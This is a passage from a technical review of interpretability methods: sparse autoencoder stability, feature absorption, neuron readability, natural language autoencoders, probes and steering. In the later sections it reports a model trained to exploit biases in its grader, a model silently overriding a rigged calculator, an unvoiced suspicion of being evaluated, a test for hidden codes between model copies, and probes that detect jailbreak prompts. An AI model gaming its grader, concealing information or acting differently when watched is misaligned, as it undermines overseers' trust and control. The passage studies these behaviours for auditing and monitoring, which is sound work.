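Experiments by Choi and colleagues also show how a similarity score can mislead. Without the penalty on similar atoms, the score on the vision model CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85. But 5,564 of that dictionary's 12,288 atoms were duplicates, and the score fell when they removed the duplicates. Papers that report stability scores should therefore also report the number of duplicate and unused atoms.

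### Absorption and splitting

Suppose a network represents "dog" by a direction p and "labrador" by a direction c, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Every labrador is a dog, so c never occurs without p. The activation for a labrador is p + c, and for any other dog it is p.

One dictionary represents every dog with a weight of 1 on atom p, and adds a weight of 1 on atom c if the dog is a labrador. The code for a labrador therefore has an ℓ1 norm of 2. If the atom q = (p + c)/√2 replaces c, the code for a labrador becomes √2 q, with a norm of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both dictionaries have two atoms and reproduce every dog exactly. If a quarter of dogs are labradors, replacing c with q lowers the average norm per dog from 1.25 to 1.10, so the ℓ1 penalty favours p and q.

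In this sparser dictionary, p is inactive on labradors, so anyone who labels it "dog" and uses it to find dogs will miss the labradors, which are a quarter of all dogs. This is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in language models in 2024. For example, an atom for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific atom covers that word. Absorption works in the dog example only because labradors are always dogs. If c sometimes occurred alone, p and q could reproduce it only as √2 q − p, which needs a negative weight.

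A limit on the number of active atoms can have the same effect without any ℓ1 penalty. Describing a labrador with q takes one atom instead of two, so the code can use another atom for something else in the text.

A larger dictionary can cause feature splitting, in which narrower atoms replace a broad one. Suppose every dog is either a labrador, p + c₁, or a poodle, p + c₂, where p is the part common to both breeds. If the dictionary has only one atom for dogs, the best choice is a blend active on both breeds. With two atoms, it can have one for each breed, and then no atom is active on all dogs. Adding p as a third atom does not lower the ℓ1 norm of the codes, because a single atom already encodes each dog.

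If the objective favours absorption, more training data should not correct it. Consistent with this, Ghosh and colleagues found that more data did not systematically reduce absorption and that dictionaries trained on less data often did better.

### Oddities that follow from the objective

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that any dictionary must satisfy to minimize squared error plus an ℓ1 penalty, given nonnegative weights and atoms of length 1. The conditions do not depend on how the data arose. They describe the best possible dictionary and codes, without the limits of a one-pass encoder.

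For two atoms, one condition relates the angle θ between them to when they are active. Let z₂ be the weight of the second atom and m₂ its average over the data, and define

u = (z₂ − m₂)/m₂

u equals −1 whenever the second atom is off. The condition requires −cos θ to lie between the smallest and largest values that u takes while the first atom is off. If the first atom represents dogs and the second represents labradors, the labrador atom is off whenever the dog atom is off, so u is always −1 in those cases. Then cos θ must equal 1, which makes the two atoms identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate atoms for a concept and a subtype that never occurs without it. Absorption and splitting avoid this problem by making the atoms active at different times.

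Similar reasoning explains three other observations:

- **Pairs of opposite atoms.** A quantity that varies along one line gets a single atom if it is at its minimum more than half the time. Otherwise, the best solution uses two atoms that point in opposite directions. Other researchers had found such pairs in Gemma 2, and the pairs disappeared when they allowed signed weights.
- **Endless splitting.** With enough atoms, each data point can have an atom that points directly at it, measured from the learned offset b. One such atom always has a lower ℓ1 norm than two atoms with different directions. This happens even without a hierarchy of concepts, although points that lie in the same direction from b can share an atom.
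- **Subtypes hidden in broad atoms.** An optimal dictionary with a dog atom cannot leave "labrador" entirely in the remainder. The dog atom must tilt towards the labrador direction, so it no longer represents dogs alone.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an ℓ1-trained sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of atoms. The same autoencoder did produce violations on French text, German text and code. In French text, for example, an atom for French loan words was active whenever an atom for "as" or "like" was. A violation can therefore be a sign that a dictionary does not fit the data it is applied to.

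A missing parent atom is therefore no evidence that the network lacks the broader concept, because the objective would remove that atom anyway. But these conditions assume an ℓ1 penalty, and they are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be correct.

### Atoms that persist in larger dictionaries

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It assumes that each representation is an exact sum of at most K atoms from a fixed but very large dictionary. Under this assumption, a smaller learned dictionary should recover the most common true atoms, and a larger one should keep them and add rarer ones. The paper's theorem guarantees that a dictionary of size m recovers an atom if the atom occurs often enough relative to the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common.

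The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, it covers a number of atoms proportional to √m, and √m is only 64 for m = 4,096. Peng and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 atoms on text embeddings (vectors that summarize whole texts) from two large models. Far more atoms matched than the guarantee covers. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

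The theory also predicts that a broad atom lost to splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues observed this for texts that start with the letter a. In a dictionary of 512 atoms, one atom was active on 88% to 100% of the texts in each of four groups, starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 atoms, the best-matching atom was still active on all the "ah" texts but on only 24% to 39% of the other groups. With 131,072 atoms, an atom for the letter a was active on 93% to 100% of every group, and the dictionary also had separate atoms for the letter pairs.

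These results can be consistent with Dorrell's because the objectives differ. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active atoms but do not penalize the size of their weights. Using both "dog" and "labrador" therefore adds no penalty if the limit allows two atoms. It can even reduce the error, because when the strengths of p and c vary independently, no single atom can reproduce every mixture, but p and c together can. An ℓ1 penalty would still apply to both weights.

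The limit on active atoms also changed with dictionary size, from 32 in the smaller dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit to 128 in the smaller dictionaries, the letter-a atom no longer disappeared. This suggests that it had split because too few atoms could be active. Even in their theory, the data do not fully determine the directions of a parent and child. Part of the parent's direction can move into the child's atom without changing when either is active, so the theorem for hierarchies guarantees only that one can recover when each is active.

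Some of the 70% of atoms that match may still have been split. Suppose there are three equally common dog breeds. A small dictionary has one dog atom along p + (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/3, and a larger one has only breed atoms such as p + c₁. The cosine similarity between the dog atom and a breed atom is 0.82, so the dog atom counts as persistent even though no atom in the larger dictionary is active on all dogs. If dogs are rare in the data, the correlation between the two atoms' activity is only about 0.58, which would fail a threshold of 0.7. Peng and colleagues also matched atoms by activity, and about 60% persisted for one model and 66% for the other, which is stronger evidence that concepts survive than the 70% match rate.

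Atoms can persist across dictionary sizes despite the low agreement between seeds. If common atoms are stable and rare ones are not, most of a small dictionary can reappear in a large one while two large dictionaries still differ in most of their atoms. The evidence for persistence comes only from text embeddings, and Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as the natural next test.

The way codes are computed also affects whether an atom stays stable as the dictionary grows. In a small dictionary that Choi and colleagues fitted to CLIP, one atom responded to golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large, with four times as many active atoms, had six related atoms for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. Allowing more active atoms therefore does not always preserve a broad atom. Standard ReLU and TopK autoencoders, however, kept an almost identical retriever atom at both sizes.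 Someone who needs an atom for a broad concept should test it on each subtype separately, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

### Controls with random networks and random atoms

An atom that reappears across seeds is reproducible, but it may not reflect anything the network learned. For example, the single-token atoms that Bricken and colleagues found in a transformer with shuffled weights would probably reappear across seeds, since they reflect which tokens are common in the text. Repeating the seed test on a shuffled network would show how much agreement the text and architecture produce alone, and only agreement beyond that level is evidence of something the network learned.

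A learned dictionary can be compared with a baseline of random atoms. Choi and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on synthetic data generated from 12,288 known atoms in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. The learned atoms had an average similarity of only 0.18 to the true ones, compared with about 0.14 for random directions, yet the autoencoder explained 40% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct a substantial part of the data while containing almost none of the atoms that generated it.

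Random directions are too weak a baseline for similarity scores on real activations, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make any two fits alike. Peng and colleagues used principal components as a stricter control. They found that 26% to 59% of atoms matched between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, compared with at most 15% of principal components and usually about 1%. The shape of the data alone is therefore unlikely to explain the agreement. But principal components with similar variances can rotate freely within the space they span, so they may be unstable even when the collections have much in common.

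### Features that are not single directions

Some disagreement between seeds may arise because a feature spans more than one direction. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a position on a circle in a plane. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point on the circle with nonnegative weights, using at most two atoms at a time. A second fit whose atoms are all rotated by 60 degrees reproduces the circle equally well. Each atom's best match in the other fit has a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would classify all six atoms as unshared, although both fits have found the same plane.

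Paulo and Belrose mention this possibility for their own results. Ghosh and colleagues cite further evidence from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that atoms that vary between seeds cluster in reproducible low-dimensional subspaces. Those atoms also carried little information for reconstructing activations or predicting the model's output. Comparing the subspaces that groups of atoms span would detect this agreement, which one-to-one matching misses.

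Peng and colleagues argue that curved structures do not rule out individual atoms. If the weights of several atoms rise and fall together as the date changes, their sum traces a curve even if the atoms' directions are unrelated. They found small groups of atoms that reproduced such curves for dates and colours. Refitting the dictionary could help distinguish this explanation from one in which the real unit is the plane containing the curve. If the curve consists of distinct atoms that sometimes occur separately, successful fits should recover the same atoms. If the plane is the real unit, they should recover the same plane but different atoms within it.

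## Reading a network without a dictionary

Two training runs can produce different dictionaries for the same network, but the network's own neurons are the same for everyone who examines it. The MLP in each layer of a transformer also has the form of a dictionary already. Neuron i adds a fixed vector wᵢ to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation aᵢ, so the MLP's output is

y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

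This sum is exact, whereas a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction leaves an error. Researchers fitted dictionaries anyway because they could not interpret the neurons, but some now think they gave up on neurons too early.

### Early evidence against neurons

Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their one-layer transformer 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) recalls a similar result from a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 that used language models to describe neurons. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

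A low score can mean that a neuron is unreadable or that its description is poor. The first comparison was also small, with one person rating 162 neurons and atoms. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, with 481 participants and two networks that classify photographs, ResNet50 and VGG16.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a particular neuron or atom, and nine contrasting images. The participant then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would give a score of 50%. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all on neurons or all on atoms.

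Colin and colleagues selected 80 neurons from each network and matched each to an atom. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, fitted a non-negative dictionary of ten atoms to the whole layer's activations on those images, and kept the atom that was most often the strongest. They also checked that the networks' decisions were at least as sensitive to these atoms as to the neurons.

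In the first experiment, participants could sometimes find the answer without recognising the pattern. If participants saw that the contrasting images all showed monkeys, for example, they could reject the new image with a monkey. The other two experiments therefore used contrasting images from similar categories.

| Network | Contrasting images | Correct with neurons (%) | Correct with atoms (%) |
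|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet50 | Similar categories | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16 | Similar categories | 77.1 | 81.5 |

If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, the second row implies that they recognised it in 52% of trials with neurons and 70% with atoms. Atoms were clearly easier to recognise, especially in deeper layers, but participants often recognised the neurons' patterns too.

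The experiment shows that a mixed neuron can often be split into clearer patterns. But each dictionary covered only images that strongly activated one neuron, so the experiment does not test the atoms of a dictionary fitted to all of a layer's activations. When Colin and colleagues looked through the trials, they also found that they had only partly solved the problem with categories.

They conclude that ResNet50 has more superposition than VGG16 because its atoms are spread over more neurons. Their score runs from 0 for an atom spread evenly over the whole layer to 1 for an atom that lies along a single neuron, and it averaged 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, atoms spread evenly over 100 and 86 neurons, respectively, would get those scores. But spread alone does not establish superposition, because distributed features can still be at right angles to each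 other.

### Goodfire's reinterpretation of superposition

In an essay published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the best-known examples of superposition. He now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability technology and so benefits if people believe neural networks can be understood. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

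Those examples came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elsewhere, a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found this circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He attributes the cat-and-car neuron's responses to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report.

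He also trained a version of InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. When he varied the network's size over a 300-fold range, small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, and large ones had neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the small networks should have combined unrelated things instead.

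This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the mixtures in InceptionV1's last layer, because the improved network was no larger. It does not rule out superposition elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in toy networks whose features they knew, and language models have to represent far more than an image classifier does.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can activate positively or negatively, and he treats each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

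These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and counts the three as related. Watching a neuron change during training is good evidence for such a link. Without that history, the link is less convincing, because people can find something in common between almost any two things. A better test is whether the proposed link predicts what else will activate the neuron.

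The estimate also depends on how many weak activations it includes. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says including weak activations mostly adds related functions, and he warns against treating the score as precise. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

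The news report also quotes two critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because someone could label 90% of the neurons correctly and still not know how thousands of them work together to produce an answer.

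### Removing weak activations and testing descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, November 2026) reports more detailed measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts. This left 320 of 4,096 activations per layer for each token and raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the normal loss were 2, the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%. They also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

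They then traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped activations with similar circuits into modes. A neuron that responds to very different texts can therefore have a single mode if it does the same job in all of them. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were still polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

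- **Detection.** A language model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Its accuracy was 95% when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A language model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.
- **Synthesis.** A language model used the description to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

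Detection against random text is the easiest of these tests, for the same reason that the label "stop" scored well against random passages. Also, if a neuron fired in one passage in 1,000, a 5% error rate would produce about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

The 73% is a share of the most that a simulation could repair. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a simulation could repair at most 0.008 of that, 73% would mean a repair of about 0.006. The synthesis test is more impressive because a vague description would be unlikely to produce record activations. But it shows only that the description includes something that activates the neuron, not everything that does.

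*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, points out that the choice of texts matters too. One purpose of interpretability is to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, so the reply proposes tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also raises the question of whether a description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. For example, knowing that a neuron for Colorado fired on a passage about Colorado adds little to what a reader of the passage already knows.

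### Sparsity in other models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 models, including the one that Goodfire used. That model also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share that the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient and reduces the share to 12% for the same 2.9% rise in loss.

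In each of four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. To stay within the 2.9% limit, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000 per token across all layers. The largest had to keep 21.5%, or about 286,000. Nobody could read that many for a single token, even if each had a perfect label, so an explanation would have to select the few that matter for a particular behaviour.

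Mixture-of-experts models may also have unusually readable neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the difference grew as the router selected fewer experts. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens routed there, which may already be similar. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with K-means instead of the router in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective, so the grouping accounts for much of their apparent clarity. Grouping may matter less in Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity. Cammarata, however, found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar.

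### What a neuron adds to the output

Some of the strongest support for neurons comes from researchers outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron makes the token "John" more likely for both. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs does not mention the name John.

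Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be distributed across neurons and still be readable. Their work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire, so it is not entirely separate from the company's interests.

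In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found circuits of neurons that were as sparse as those made from SAE atoms. A circuit is a set of connected parts that produces a particular behaviour. For their neurons, they used the activations inside the MLP. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the individual coordinates of the MLP's output as the baseline. Each of those coordinates is a sum over many neurons, and no nonlinearity acts on it separately, so there is little reason to expect it to have a meaning of its own.

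This distinction may also explain how neurons can be readable even if superposition exists. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP's neurons. The residual stream needs more compression because it carries information between all the layers, while superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, a dictionary may be unnecessary for the neurons but still useful for the residual stream.

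### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also describes the residual stream, but it uses ordinary text instead of a list of atoms. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and predicts the activation. Training minimizes the average of

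‖h − R(t)‖²

where t is the text and R(t) is the reconstructor's prediction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards texts that lead to a smaller error.

This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on another model's summaries of the text up to each recorded activation. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. The NLAs explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after the initial training and 60% to 80% when finished.

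The two copies could still develop a private code in which ordinary words carry hidden information. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French before reconstruction. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly, so most of the useful information was probably in the texts' ordinary meaning.

The researchers also edited the NLA's text to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's text at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced every reference to the rabbit rhyme with one about a mouse, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two predicted activations to the model's activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped using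 "rabbit" as its rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the completions made little sense.

Simply promoting the word "mouse" might have the same effect. In another test, Claude was asked for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text made odd answers much more common. Because the edit did not name the answer, this is better evidence that the text captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not reappear on Anthropic's public interface.

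### A sentence compared with a list of atoms

A sentence can express relationships that a list of atoms leaves out. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 solved an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but a rigged calculator returned 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's texts suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the calculator's result. A list containing "ends in 91" and "ends in 92" would not show where each number came from or which one Claude used.

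But atoms are more precise than text, because a sparse code gives each atom's exact contribution to the reconstruction and a sentence has no such weights. Researchers can delete a claim from the text and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets, but the result may depend on the other claims. The verbalizer also samples its words at random, so the same activation can produce different texts.

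The encoder directly determines an atom's strength, so errors of interpretation come from the atom's label, whereas an NLA can invent content. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce, though most were at least related to the topic. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

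Claims about what a model believes are harder to verify than claims about its input, which anyone can check by reading the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA texts reveal that Claude suspects it is being evaluated. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 texts expressed this suspicion. They counted 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluation sets. In seven of those ten sets, Claude never voiced the suspicion. Making the evaluations more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The texts therefore seem to track the suspicion, but the rates do not measure how strongly Claude holds it.

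The reconstruction error helps only a little with checking individual claims. On average, deleting true claims raised it more than deleting false ones, but the difference was unreliable for any one text. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may add inferences that are not in the activation. An SAE's encoder has much less capacity to do this because it applies only one matrix and a simple nonlinearity.

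In one auditing experiment, agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Agents with an NLA could identify this motive without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help, because they had atoms for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. However, the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn on knowledge of the biases in its own weights as well as on the activations. The finding is still useful to an auditor, but this makes it harder to tell what a particular activation contained.

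An NLA is most useful for suggesting explanations that other methods can test. In the calculator example, the researchers checked the NLA's account using atoms. An "ends in 91" atom was active while Claude read the problem, before the calculator returned a result, and it influenced the final answer more than the "ends in 92" atom from that result.

Computation also limits how much text an NLA can cover. The reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The NLA then generates about 500 tokens to explain each activation, so explaining every token in a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens.

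## Using atoms to detect concepts and change behaviour

An atom with a convincing label can still be poor at detecting a concept or changing behaviour. Someone who wants to flag harmful requests, or stop a model from behaving in a certain way, can test whether atoms work better than simpler methods without settling whether the atoms are the network's true features.

### Reading and editing one atom

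To detect a concept, a monitor computes the sparse code of each activation h and raises a flag when the weight zⱼ of the concept's atom exceeds a threshold. To change behaviour, known as steering, researchers edit h while the network runs. They can add a multiple of the atom:

h′ = h + αdⱼ

They can also clamp the atom's weight to a chosen value c. This means computing the code, replacing zⱼ with c, decoding, and adding back the original reconstruction error. Everything except the edited atom cancels, which leaves

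h′ = h + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ

Setting c = 0 removes the atom's contribution. Anthropic set c to a large value for the Golden Gate Bridge atom, and the resulting chatbot brought the bridge into its responses. Some experiments leave out the error term when they pass on the edited reconstruction, so they also delete everything the dictionary didn't capture.

Overlap between atoms makes concepts harder to detect and remove. Suppose h = 3d₁ + 2d₂, where both atoms have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.5. The dot product of h with d₁ is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, although the weight of d₁ is 3. Deleting 3d₁ leaves 2d₂, whose dot product with d₁ is 1. If a later layer responds whenever the dot product with d₁ is above 0.5, it will still respond. Subtracting 4d₁ from h instead brings the dot product with d₁ to zero, but it lowers the dot product with d₂ to 1.5, less than the 2 that d₂ contributes by itself.

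An encoder row can correct for the overlap. In the earlier example with two similar atoms, w = (4/3)d₁ − (2/3)d₂ gives w·h = 3, the true weight of d₁. But the correction doesn't change what later layers read. Clamping the weight of d₁ to 10 doubles the reading along d₂, from 3.5 to 7, even though the weight of d₂ stays at 2.

### Probes and steering vectors

With labelled examples, nobody needs a dictionary. A linear probe is a classifier that computes

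p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + c))

Training adjusts w and the offset c until p is near 1 for activations with the concept and near 0 for the rest. A steering vector is a direction added to activations to change the output. One of the simplest is the difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Its dot product with h can also be used to detect the concept.

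A vector that detects a concept well can still steer badly. The row w above detects d₁ perfectly because it cancels the overlap with d₂. Adding 3w to an activation adds 4d₁ − 2d₂, which strengthens the first concept but suppresses the second. For a similar reason, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats the atoms, rather than the encoder's rows, as the features.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the labels in a public list of sparse autoencoder atoms and had a language model write texts containing each concept. The supervised methods had 144 examples per concept. The detection test included near misses, such as texts that use a relevant word in another sense. Its score, the AUC, is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the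 concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, the researchers gave the models ordinary instructions while steering them towards a concept. A language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

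| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (small trained changes to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Atom chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Atom chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
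| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Much of the detection gap came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the atom, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so vocabulary alone was enough to do well on this test.

An average steering score of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of the responses scored at least 1 on all three criteria, because those responses have a harmonic mean of at least 1 and all others get 0. Choosing a better detector didn't help, and stronger steering made responses follow instructions less well with every method. Prompting had an advantage because developers train these models to follow prompts.

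### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

A code computed from an activation cannot contain information that the activation lacks. Atoms could still help a classifier by making the right rule easier to find, especially when data are scarce or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page.

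For each task, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 atoms whose average weights differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those weights. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression and small neural networks, trained on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they picked whichever method did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then checked whether including the atom-based classifiers among the candidates raised that score.

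With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an atom-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Atoms gave no meaningful advantage when the training set was reduced to as few as two examples or when one class was made rare. They also did no better than logistic regression when up to half the training labels were wrong.

Atoms often did worse on eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. A single atom detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French ones. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, so its label had been too broad. Absorption can cause similar misses within one language.

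Kantamneni and colleagues found that the choice of baseline may explain why an earlier Anthropic result favoured atoms. When their classifiers used only the last token of each text, atoms won on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when they took each atom's maximum over all tokens, then fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baselines a better way to combine tokens. The researchers report in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for atoms repeatedly disappeared when they worked harder on the alternative.

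### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more safety-relevant test in 2025, in which classifiers had to detect harmful intent in user prompts. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. Others were harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking how many words it contains. The training set had 4,046 prompts. A further test set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

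A linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single atom could fit the training data. Combinations of around 20 atoms fit it and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half of the gap to the linear probe.

Part of the problem was that the dictionary had lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the original dictionary's reconstructions, its AUC was 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. This comparison does not depend on choosing a few atoms.

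Atoms did help the team find a mistake in its data. An atom that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed such clues before the final comparison, so the linear probe couldn't learn them either. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems by looking at the texts that most activated an ordinary classifier, so a dictionary may not be necessary for this.

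After these and other negative results, the DeepMind team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that sparse probing is a poor test of a dictionary, because a classifier restricted to a few atoms might not generalize better even if the atoms matched the model's concepts perfectly. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a large gap on a concept people care about still counts against the method, whether the model has no such concept or the dictionary failed to find it. That reply is convincing if the aim is to build a detector. The test is weaker evidence about whether the atoms describe the model's own concepts, since people defined "harmful intent" and the model may divide requests differently.

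### Choosing better atoms for steering

The texts that activate an atom may reveal little about what it does to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately. They first projected each atom onto the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it should promote most. The input score is the share of the atom's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strengthened the atom while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and computed

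P = (1 − r/V)p

where r and p are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The score is P with the edit minus P without it.

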